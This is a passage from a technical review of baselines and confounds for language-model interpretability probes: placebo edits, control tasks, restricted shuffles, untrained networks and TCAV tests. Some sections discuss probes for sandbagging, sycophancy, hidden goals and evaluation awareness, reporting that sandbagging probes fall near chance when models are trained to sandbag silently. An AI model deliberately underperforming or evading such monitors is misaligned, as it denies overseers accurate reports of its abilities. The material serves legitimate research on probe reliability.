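Rewriting only a review's comments about the food moved these Qwen probes' service score by more than half the gap between the scores for praise and criticism of the service. The median size of the placebo shifts was 0.01 to 0.06, depending on the setting. The biography result is perhaps a more useful warning, because 65 of the 70 Qwen probes had equivalent AUROCs, but their sensitivity to gender varied more than fourfold.

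Choosing the most accurate probe doesn't ensure that it is specific. Among reasonably accurate probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings. The target-only edits Klein had for the restaurant reviews didn't distinguish specific probes either. They moved every near-best probe by 0.84 to 1.19 of the class gap, whether its sensitivity to food was close to zero or as high as 0.89.

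The two product-review settings help to identify the cause. When Klein imposed the same correlation on the training samples, median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. In natural reviews, 64 per cent of negative reviews contain a negation, against 30 per cent of positive ones, whereas first-person wording is about equally common in both. Probes that absorbed whatever usually goes with a negative opinion would therefore have been more sensitive to negation. These probes had picked up an association between first-person wording and opinion that existed only in the training sample.

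### Training and choosing a more specific probe

Balancing the training sample so that target and nuisance were unrelated mostly removed the association, as expected if the sample creates it. The signed sensitivities of near-best probes stayed within 0.08 of zero for biographies and product reviews, but some Qwen probes still reached 0.28 on restaurant reviews. A likely reason is that the directions for praise of the service and praise of the food overlap, with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83.

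Food edits also moved the service scores of individual reviews more than the signed average suggests. For a typical Qwen probe after balanced training, the average shift was 0.25 ignoring direction, but the signed average was only 0.07. This might be tolerable for comparing the average scores of two restaurants, but probably not for sorting individual reviews.

A researcher who must train on correlated data can still select probes using texts in which target and nuisance disagree. Klein set aside development texts of this kind, such as reviews that praise the service and fault the food, and chose the probe with the highest AUROC on them. This requires labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. On the restaurant reviews, near-best Qwen probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on data with the usual correlation but only 0.44 to 0.69 on the conflicting reviews.

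Klein also tried an erased probe, which estimates the direction in which activations change when the nuisance varies and the target stays fixed, removes that direction, and fits a logistic regression. The table gives the sensitivity of the chosen probe under each rule, first for Qwen and then for Gemma.

| Nuisance | Highest ordinary AUROC | Highest AUROC on conflicting texts | Same rule, erased probes included |
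|---|---|---|---|
| Praise of the food | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| First person | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.04 |
| Negation | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

On average, ordinary AUROC fell by at most 0.012 with the second rule and 0.007 with the third, so there is little reason not to use these rules when nuisance labels exist. But 0.34 is still about a third of the class gap, and a high AUROC on conflicting texts doesn't prove that a probe is specific. In those texts, every review that praises the service faults the food, so a probe that detected complaints about food would rank them perfectly.

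Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, got a larger improvement from balanced training. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had learned to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests, a common way to build a probe for evaluation awareness. A language model then rewrote chat requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and the probe classified 94.5 per cent of them as evaluation. When the language model instead gave the requests an academic tone without changing their structure, the rate was about zero. A probe trained on data in which both classes contained both formats classified only 7.2 per cent of the restructured requests as evaluation.

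The 7.2 per cent is weaker evidence about evaluation awareness than it seems, because each combination of class and format came from its own dataset, and the test texts came from the same four datasets as the training texts. A probe that had learned to recognise the datasets would have done just as well. The 94.5 per cent is stronger evidence, because the original requests and their restructured versions had the same content, yet the original probe assigned them to opposite classes.

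### Random words in unlabelled data

In Klein's experiments, the probe picked up the nuisance through the labels. An earlier experiment showed that a probe trained without labels can pick up a nuisance unrelated to the target.

Such probes were attractive because people can't always say which statements are true, and because labels written by people may teach a probe what people believe instead of what the model knows. In 2022 Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which uses only the logical relation between a statement and its negation. For film reviews, the researcher makes two copies of each prompt, one ending with the claim that the review is positive and the other with the claim that it is negative. The probe gives each claim a probability, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, and training minimises

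[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when the probe assigns one of the claims a near-zero probability of being true. The hope was that few properties besides truth would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the prompts can satisfy them. They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half. A probe that outputs *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for every Banana prompt, and the reverse for every Shed prompt, makes both terms zero for every review, the best possible value, while ignoring the reviews completely.

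The proof shows only that such a solution exists. Whether training finds it depends on the activations. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how training can find it even though both copies of a prompt end in the same word. Suppose one number in the activation is 3 higher for the "positive" copy than for the "negative" copy when the prompt ends in "Banana", but only 1 higher when it ends in "Shed". Before training, the method subtracts the average activation of all positive copies from each positive copy, and does the same for the negative ones. This removes the average difference of 2 and leaves a difference of +1 for Banana and −1 for Shed. A probe that uses this number gives the two copies opposite answers, as the training objective requires, and sorts the reviews by their last word.

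Farquhar and colleagues found that, with the added words, contrast-consistent search on Chinchilla-70B did no better than chance at classifying reviews as positive or negative. Many of the 50 training runs, which differed only in their random starting point, produced a probe that identified the added word with 100 per cent accuracy. Two simpler label-free methods, principal component analysis and clustering, also found the word. A probe trained with labels still worked well, so the activations did contain the sentiment of the reviews.

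Balancing the data therefore doesn't protect a label-free probe from learning the wrong feature. "Banana" was made independent of the target, so using it would not have helped a probe trained with labels. Without labels, nothing in the training objective favours sentiment over any other conspicuous two-way split. The property that the probes missed was the sentiment of film reviews, so the experiment doesn't show that language models lack a representation of truth.

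Real datasets rarely contain text ending in "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues also inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, randomly making her think the review is positive or negative. The label-free probes predicted her opinion. They may detect the beliefs of simulated people, but the researchers point out that they may only detect whether two words match, since "positive" or "negative" appears both in Alice's opinion and in the final claim. Having Alice say instead that she adored the film or walked out would remove the repeated word and test which explanation is right.

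Laurito and colleagues later tried to repair the method by grouping prompt pairs with similar activations and then subtracting the averages within each group. In the example, this removes the difference of 3 from the Banana pairs and the difference of 1 from the Shed pairs, so the word no longer separates them. On Mistral-7B with random added words, the change raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on sentiment from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for a labelled probe. Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's opinion affected the newer models less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

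*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods on solutions to school mathematics problems, adding one of three features to a randomly chosen solution. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when a character in the prompt agreed with the solution. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the feature was extra punctuation, and within 2 when it was a changed verb tense. An irrelevant feature therefore lowers accuracy roughly in proportion to how prominent it is for the model, as Farquhar and colleagues had proposed. No method handled such features reliably, not even those that learn from labelled examples of an easier task.

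A feature can also be too inconspicuous to find. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a newer method that has a model label data so that the labels are consistent with each other. In a test the method was bound to fail, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model. The method did no better than guessing.

### Deleting the evidence

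An edit can also remove the text that gives a behaviour away. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) did this for probes that detect bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task). System prompts and written reasoning often state the behaviour, and filtering out the tokens that did so lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. The researchers also trained models to behave in these ways without mentioning it. On these models, the probes' AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests.

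Such evidence, like the words associated with pain, is a problem only for some purposes. But a keyword search or a second model reading the transcript could also find a system prompt instruction to fail a test. Researchers want probes for cases where the text contains no such evidence, and in those cases the sandbagging probe performed close to chance.

Part of the drop may instead occur because transcripts with missing tokens are unlike the complete transcripts the probe was trained on. The appropriate placebo is to remove an equal number of tokens that carry no information about the behaviour.

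*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports an even larger fall for probes that detect malicious requests. When the researchers removed the most predictive words, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. They conclude that the probes count keywords. It seems clear that the probes depend on those words, but a probe that had only lost its evidence would be guessing, with an AUROC near 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means the ranking was almost fully reversed, so the two classes of request must still have differed systematically after the edit. The deletion may have created that difference.

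Other probes do better when the wording is misleading. The probes in *Structured but Silent* (2026) predict which capabilities a request calls for, along three dimensions. They got all three right for 60 per cent of 220 requests with misleading surface cues, while classifiers given only the text did so for 36 to 39 per cent.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) removed the difference in the text. Two specially trained models each denied having a certain hidden goal, and only one was lying. With the written reasoning left out, the transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. The wording can hardly explain this, but the models were trained separately, so their activations may differ for reasons unrelated to lying. In another test, the researchers compared a model's true hidden goal with other goals, and a probe told them apart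 with an AUROC of up to 0.997. This test varied the wording instead of the model, so the two results together are more convincing than either alone.

### Faulty edits and unnamed nuisances

All of these comparisons assume that an edit changes only what the researcher intended. Language models don't reliably make such edits. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this problem in reward models, which score replies during the training of a language model. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to make each review begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which makes it look as if beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

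They correct for this by rewriting the text a second time, to restore its original property, and comparing the two rewritten versions. The second rewrite, which began with a vowel again but was now free of errors, also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero. The same procedure should work for a probe, which also turns a text into a number. It works only if the unwanted changes are alike in both directions and add to the score independently of the edited property.

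Klein's negation edits seem to violate the first of these assumptions. Removing a negation tends to sharpen an opinion, as when "not good" becomes "bad", while adding one tends to weaken it, as when "one-of-a-kind" becomes "not ordinary". Consistent with this, negation edits moved the scores by a median of 0.07 to 0.09, compared with 0.03 for the placebo, whether or not negation had accompanied negative reviews in training. A second rewrite would restore the original strength along with the original wording, so the error would not cancel.

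Unintended changes can also hide an effect. Some of Devbunova's restructured chat requests contained answers that the rewriting model had filled in. The probe classified 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice versions as evaluation before these answers were removed, and 94 or 95 per cent afterwards. The restructuring also arguably changed more than the format. A model that receives a question with four lettered options has some reason to think that it is taking a test, whoever first asked the question. If evaluation awareness means recognising such signs, the edit changed the probe's target too.

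For some nuisances, a clean edit may not exist. In an additional experiment on toxic comments, Klein replaced references to Muslims or LGBTQ people with references to Christians or straight people. Both judges accepted only 13 per cent of these swaps, and 29 per cent of swaps in the opposite direction. For example, if a comment says that a baker discriminated against a gay couple, making the couple straight changes the meaning of the accusation.

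Placebo edits are often much smaller than the edits they are supposed to calibrate. Klein acknowledges this for the restaurant reviews, where crowd workers rewrote whole phrases and the placebo changed single words. After balanced training, food edits moved the typical Qwen score by 0.25 and placebos by 0.06, and some of that gap may come from the difference in how much text was rewritten. A fairer placebo would rewrite the sentence about the food just as thoroughly without changing the opinion it expresses, for example by turning "The soup was cold" into "The broth had no warmth left in it".

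*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) has a more serious mismatch between its control and the difference it is meant to test. To show that activations in Qwen2-7B reflect whether an answer is correct rather than its style, the researchers put phrases such as "Simply put" in front of each answer. These variations accounted for only 5.4 per cent of the variance in the part of the activations that separated correct from incorrect answers. But the answers themselves stayed the same word for word, whereas a correct and an incorrect answer can differ throughout. The result suggests that opening phrases have little effect, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the answers' own wording.

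Klein used two judges, a Qwen model and gpt-oss-120b, to catch bad edits, but they often disagreed. Cohen's kappa was between 0.06 and 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, mainly because the Qwen judge was much stricter. It accepted 44 to 72 per cent of the placebo edits, while gpt-oss-120b accepted 88 to 97 per cent. Klein also planted errors in good edits to see which ones the judges would miss. When the error made an opinion clearly stronger or weaker, gpt-oss-120b accepted 58 to 68 per cent of the edits, but both judges accepted the same edit in at most 18 per cent of cases.

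Requiring both judges to agree raised the share of correct edits from 83 to 94 per cent, according to human labels for the restaurant reviews, but it also rejected half of the correct edits. The filter also affected the food sensitivities of near-best probes, which ranged across both models from 0.26 to 0.89 on the accepted edits and from 0.41 to 1.15 on all edits. The ranking of the probes hardly changed, so Klein's comparisons between probes are more reliable than any single figure for how much the food matters.

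Researchers can make nuisance-only edits only for nuisances they have thought of. Placebo edits can help find the others if they are varied enough. Changing the layout, translating the text into another language and back, or reordering the sentences should not change the probe's score, so a large shift after one of these edits suggests a nuisance the researchers hadn't considered. Devbunova's probe would have failed a placebo edit that only changed the layout of a request.

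Such a failure can't be blamed on the wording without a comparison. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that an "honesty direction" with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on its original questions dropped to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded ones. But the reworded questions were also new to the probe, and the amount of rewording made almost no difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.59 when only some words changed, 0.59 when the sentence structure changed and 0.58 after translation into another language and back. The direction may have failed because the questions were new. Scoring the same questions in their original wording would have tested this.

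## Random labels and untrained networks as baselines

A probe that fails on new questions may have memorised its training examples. An activation holds thousands of numbers, so even a linear probe can memorise many examples. To measure how much a probe can memorise, researchers train it again on random labels. Another baseline keeps the real labels but takes the activations from an untrained network, which shows how much of the probe's accuracy depends on what the network learned.

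### A fixed random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the random-label baseline for probes of grammar. For a probe that assigns one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in a sentence, it works as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the data.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, with the same frequencies as the real tags.
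3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, in both the training and the test sentences.
4. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and measure its accuracy on the test sentences.

The control task assigns each word a random tag, and the probe is trained to predict that tag from the word's activation. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. It can only guess the tag of a word that was not in the training sentences. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

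Suppose there are only two tags and eight words, all equally common in the training and test data.

| Word | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| dog | noun | verb |
| cat | noun | noun |
| song | noun | verb |
| tree | noun | noun |
| eat | verb | verb |
| sing | verb | noun |
| bring | verb | noun |
| grow | verb | verb |

A probe that can only tell nouns from verbs gets every real tag right. On the control task it must give all four nouns the same answer and all four verbs the same answer, so it is right half the time, and its selectivity is 50 percentage points. A probe that recognises each word separately also gets every real tag right, so the real task alone would not distinguish the two probes. But it scores 100 per cent on the control task as well, so its selectivity is 0.

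Hewitt and Liang used activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained their probes on 39,832 sentences. They compared linear probes with small neural networks that have one or two hidden layers between the activation and the tag.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
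| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random tags. Cutting that layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training and was the most popular way of restraining probes, did not make these larger probes more selective. Even the linear probe memorised a lot, getting 71.2 per cent of the random tags right.

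Control tasks have since become a common check on trained classifiers, but Noël notes that the practice has not spread to directions computed as a difference in means.

### What selectivity measures

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that the control task doesn't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task every word has a single tag. A lookup table of the training words and their tags would therefore solve the task perfectly, except on words missing from the training data. They also questioned penalising a probe for memorising, since learning a language involves memorising many words.

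The control task is meant to measure how well a probe can act as a lookup table, so it isn't much of an objection that a probe can solve it that way. A more serious objection is that high control accuracy shows only that a probe can memorise thousands of arbitrary labels. It doesn't show that the probe did so on the real task, where the activations may have made an easier solution possible.

Testing on words absent from the training data would answer this directly. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) does something similar for probes that predict statistics of words and short word sequences. No word or sequence in their test data occurs in their training data, so memorisation does not help a control probe.

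Pimentel and colleagues also questioned the distinction between finding information in activations and learning the task. A network computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does, and they contain just as much if no two sentences produce the same activations. In that case, a powerful enough probe could recover the parts of speech from almost any network. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train and compare it with a probe given less information.

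Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's activations with static vectors for the same words, which carry no context. BERT's activations gave more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. The largest gain was in Korean, at 8.8 per cent of the total uncertainty about the tag. In several languages the estimated gain was negative, though the true gain cannot be, because the activation determines the word. The probes had too little data to extract everything the activations contained. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that how easily a probe can extract information therefore matters, and that they have no good measure of it.

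Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) showed in *Probing via Prompting* that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, even though the labels are random. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that trains a prefix of 200 artificial tokens so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. They then reset all of GPT-2's weights to random values and repeated the experiment. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for real tags and then for control tags.

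| Method | Trained GPT-2 | Reset GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.3 / 74.5 | 13.1 / 7.7 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 94.0 / 69.6 | 47.9 / 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 / 48.8 | 38.8 / 35.8 |

Control accuracy fell for every method, although the random labels were equally meaningless in both networks. The two baselines also support different conclusions about the prefix. It has the lowest selectivity on the trained network, which suggests that it memorises the most. But on the reset network it barely beats always choosing the most common tag (12.6 per cent), which suggests that it learns the least by itself.

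A difference in selectivity between two networks or layers can therefore mean that word identities are easier to read in one of them. Hewitt and Liang interpreted their ELMo results this way. From the first layer to the second, accuracy on the real task fell slightly, from 97.2 to 96.6, while accuracy on the control task fell more, from 71.2 to 65.2.

Selectivity is most useful for choosing between probes that perform about equally well on the same activations. If a linear probe matches a larger one on the real task but does much worse on random labels, less of the linear probe's accuracy comes from memorising. A large gap between a probe's accuracy on real and random labels also shows that the real labels follow some regularity in the activations that the random labels lack. That regularity could belong to a nuisance attribute, so high selectivity doesn't establish that the representation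 encodes the target property, although Barez and colleagues take it to indicate this.

A probe's accuracy on random labels measures memorisation only if the same items occur in training and testing. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigns each question in a visual benchmark a random answer from A to D and attributes any control accuracy above chance to the probe's capacity. But the paper scores its probes by cross-validation, on questions outside their training data, and no probe can predict the random answer to a new question. Control accuracy should be about 25 per cent for a probe of any size, so the selectivity of over 25 points that the paper reports for some probes is only their accuracy above chance.

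### Shuffling within groups

Random labels remove every link between the activations and the target, including links the researcher already knows about and finds uninteresting. A restricted shuffle preserves the link through a known confound by swapping labels only between examples that match on that confound. The confound then predicts the shuffled labels as well as it predicted the real ones.

Suppose a researcher has 100 activations from the start of texts, of which 80 are positive, and 100 from the end, of which 20 are positive. A probe that detects only the position has an AUROC of 0.80. Shuffling the labels across all 200 activations leaves about half of each group positive, so the control probe scores about 0.50, and the gap of 0.30 looks like a success. Shuffling the labels within each group keeps 80 positives at the start and 20 at the end. The control probe can then also learn the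 position, so it scores 0.80 and the gap disappears.

In *Refit the Probe* (2026), every position in a sequence has a label, and the control swaps whole series of labels between sequences. This preserves how common each label is at each position. On three synthetic tasks, control accuracy stayed within 0.25 percentage points of the accuracy expected from position alone. On the Dyck task, control accuracy was about 24 per cent, while probes for the real labels reached 100 per cent.

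Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used a restricted shuffle on a less artificial problem. They recorded a model's activations while it reasoned in writing, then transplanted each activation into a run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labeled an activation positive if the transplant led to the correct answer. Transplants from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often than those from later ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting the position.

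They trained one probe for each of 25 tasks on two models and built two controls. The first gives all activations at a position the same random label, which measures how well the probe can recognise positions. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which measures how much the position helps with the real task. The table gives the mean AUROC over the tasks.

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
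|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Position therefore explains little of the probes' success. The real probe outscored the within-position control in all 50 cases, but one of those probes barely beat chance. On causal judgement questions, the Qwen probe had an AUROC of only 0.524, and its control happened to score 0.482.

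The shuffle also moves labels between questions. If most activations from the reasoning about an easy question lead to the correct answer, a probe could succeed by detecting easy questions. The control probe can't succeed this way, because shuffling within positions breaks the link between questions and labels. The gap between the two probes would therefore partly reflect how well a probe can detect easy questions. Mehrafarin and Konstas could test this by shuffling labels within each question instead.

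In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the matrix that a language model uses to turn its last activation into a score for each possible next token. The matrix has one row per token, and the probes predicted from a row whether its token belongs to a category such as nouns for animals. The probes' inputs are weights instead of activations, but confounds are still a problem because animal words may also differ from other tokens in frequency or length. To control for this, they shuffled the category labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length, type, spacing and row size. They also compared each category with random sets of tokens matched on the same properties.

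In Pythia-160M, median accuracy across 35 categories rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end, where 0.5 is guessing. By training step 512, 33 categories scored above the 95th percentile of both sets of controls, and by step 1,000 all 35 did. (Each set had only 20 random versions per category, which limits how small a p-value the comparison can give.)

One of the 35 successes, the probe for nouns that describe relations, was spurious. It had succeeded by recognising variants of words in its training data. "Dog" and "dog" are separate tokens, and 37 per cent of the category members in the test data had a variant of the same word in the training data. When He and colleagues repeated the experiment with all variants of a word on the same side of the split, median accuracy at the end of training fell only to 0.841, but this probe scored 0.500 throughout. Shuffling the labels had not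 revealed the problem because it gave "Dog" and "dog" unrelated labels, so recognising variants did not help the control probes.

### Untrained networks

A network with random weights still passes information about its input from layer to layer. If a probe performs as well on the random network's activations as on the trained network's, training added little that the probe uses.

Using Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues tested a probe on prompts in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The probe had to tell whether the recipient was the first or the second person named. Its accuracy was 0.928 before the network had any training, so a high score on this task later in training is weak evidence that the network learned to represent the recipient.

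Researchers differ in how much of the network they randomise. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers that combine each word with its context. A linear probe identified 96.3 per cent of parts of speech from this partly random network and 96.6 per cent from ELMo's trained second layer. The probe on the partly random network did much better on the control task (75.7 against 65.2 per cent), so it may have relied more on recognising individual words. Hewitt and Liang infer that the trained layer contains information about grammar that the small difference in part-of-speech accuracy doesn't reflect.

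Li and colleagues reset the word vectors too, and accuracy on GPT-2 fell to between 13 and 48 per cent. Resetting everything tests the effect of training as a whole, while keeping the word vectors isolates its effect on the context layers. The full reset is easier to beat because it also makes the words harder to recognise, so a probe can beat it using word identity alone. Comparing the probe with static word vectors, as Pimentel and colleagues did, is a stricter test of whether context matters.

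### Interpretable features in random transformers

Untrained networks are also a useful baseline for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation from a few features in a large set. No one specifies the features beforehand, so researchers have a language model describe each one from texts in which it is active. A feature counts as interpretable if a language model can use the description to predict where else it is active.

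In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained such autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model, but the randomised versions scored worse in the smallest.

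A negative control gave the trained network a new random vector each time a token occurred, so no word had a consistent representation. Measured interpretability dropped nearly to chance. The measure can therefore give a negative result, but a random network still passes as long as each word keeps the same vector.

Most features in the randomised networks were active on one or a few specific tokens, while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. A feature that is active only on the word "the" is easy to describe and predict, so it gets a high score even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average interpretability scores are not enough to show that autoencoders find more in trained networks than in randomised ones.

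*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a follow-up on Pythia-1B. Features from the trained network again scored only slightly higher on interpretability than features from the random network, but they scored much higher on most of the tests that use labelled concepts, including one that trains probes on a small number of features. Ordinary probes on the activations reached 94 per cent accuracy in the trained network and 84 per cent in the random one. Tests with known labels can therefore detect the effect of training, although much of the probes' accuracy didn't require training.

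The random network did better on one test, which measures whether removing the features for one class damages only the probe for that class. *SAEBench* warns that this score isn't comparable between networks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives another reason to discount it: when the test removes 500 features, the score gets worse as an autoencoder trains.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an autoencoder needs to learn its features. They kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.69 on probing with a few features, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones.

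One of their baselines is only partly random, because it lets each feature's direction move during training as long as its cosine with the random starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. A feature's direction can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting one, which leaves considerable room for learning.

### Why a learned nuisance passes

Both baselines can fail to reveal a nuisance attribute that the network has learned and that accompanies the target. One example is the restaurant-review probe whose score is T + 0.5N, where T is praise of the service, the target, and N is praise of the food. A control probe trained on a random label for each review would get about half of new reviews right, whichever attribute the original probe detected. The selectivity would therefore be 50 points for both T and T + 0.5N. In that example, even a probe that detected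 only praise of the food would get 75 per cent of the reviews right, 25 points more than the control. An untrained network doesn't help either, because training a network to read reviews improves its representation of both attributes.

Some researchers therefore add a baseline that uses only the text. *Excess Separability* (2026) looks for signs that a model has already seen a benchmark's questions by testing how well the model's activations separate two sets of items. The sets may also differ in wording, so the method requires comparing the result with both random labels and the strongest classifier the researcher can build from surface differences. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a text classifier based on sequences of three to five characters. Such baselines can reveal a nuisance variable that shows in the wording, but a weak text classifier may miss one that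 the network represents well.

If the researcher has labels for the nuisance, a restricted shuffle can preserve its correlation with the target labels. In the restaurant data, the service labels would be shuffled separately among reviews that praise the food and reviews that fault it. Three quarters of the reviews that praise the food would still be labelled as good service, as would one quarter of those that fault it, so with enough reviews a control probe could reach 75 per cent by detecting whether the food is praised. The original probe gets 100 per cent, so it detects something besides the food, but the food could still influence its score, because T and T + 0.5N both pass this test.

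Sahoo and colleagues examined a probe that classified types of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 33. Ordinary random labels would have given it a selectivity of about 67 points, but the restricted shuffle would have given it zero. All the problems in each benchmark had the same label, so shuffling within benchmarks would have changed nothing, and the control probe would also have scored 100 per cent.

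## Random directions and random concept sets as baselines

A control task measures how much a trained probe can memorise. Memorisation matters less when researchers compute a direction as a difference in means and score it on a separate set of texts, but many other directions might score about as well. To test this, researchers repeat the measurement with directions that have no connection to the concept, such as noise vectors or directions computed from random examples. The real direction has to score higher than these baselines.

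### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, use random examples as part of a method for image networks. To find a direction for stripes, they collect photographs of striped things and random photographs, then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector, *v*, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

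They then test whether the network uses this direction when it recognises, say, zebras. For a zebra photograph *x* with activation *a*, the sensitivity is the rate at which the network's zebra output *h* rises as the activation moves along *v*:

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of zebra photographs with a positive *S*. A score near 1 means moving towards "striped" nearly always raises the zebra output, and a score of 0.5 means it raises the output as often as it lowers it. The score reflects the direction's effect on the output, which an AUROC doesn't measure.

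Kim and colleagues checked TCAV scores against a known answer by training networks on pictures with captions, some of them wrong, written into the image. A network that relies on the captions does badly on pictures without them, and the TCAV scores for captions and image content largely agreed with the networks' accuracy on such pictures.

A weakness of the method, as Kim and colleagues point out, is that even two sets of random photographs produce a vector that gets a score. They therefore train each concept's vector many times, typically 500, with a new random set each time, and use a t-test to compare the average score with 0.5. In one layer of the network GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the test filtered it out.

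### More runs without more examples

The runs usually use the same concept photographs and differ only in their random photographs, as Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) describe in *Explaining Explainability*. This makes the p-value hard to interpret.

Suppose a researcher has 30 photographs of stripes, and the TCAV scores average 0.53 over *R* runs with a standard deviation of 0.10. The test statistic is

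*t* = (0.53 − 0.5) / (0.10/√*R*)

Increasing the number of runs from 10 to 500 raises *t* from 0.95 to 6.7 and lowers the p-value from about 0.37 to below one in a billion, even though the researcher still has the same 30 photographs and the same average score.

Each of the 500 runs uses a different set of random photographs but the same photographs of stripes. If *v* is a difference in means, its variance is the sum of one part that depends on the number of concept photographs and another that depends on the number of random ones. Averaging over runs removes the second part but leaves the first unchanged. Because the concept photographs are the same in every run, the first part doesn't show up in the spread between runs either. If thirty random photographs replaced the striped ones, their peculiarities would also push the average score a little above or below 0.5. With enough runs, that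 deviation would be statistically significant too.

Nicolson and colleagues compare the concept's scores with those of vectors trained on pairs of random sets, instead of with 0.5. This is a better reference point, but the p-value still shrinks as the number of runs grows. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) also draws new concept images for each of its 20 runs. But two sets of 100 images from its pool of 452 share about 22 images on average, so the runs are not independent. The 20 runs for the null distribution all reuse one fixed random set, so the original problem recurs in the null distribution.

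### Shuffling the photographs

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, replace the t-test with a permutation test. They shuffle the photographs' concept labels, build a vector from the shuffled sets and compute its score, typically repeating this 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled vectors whose score is at least as far from 0.5 as the real vector's.

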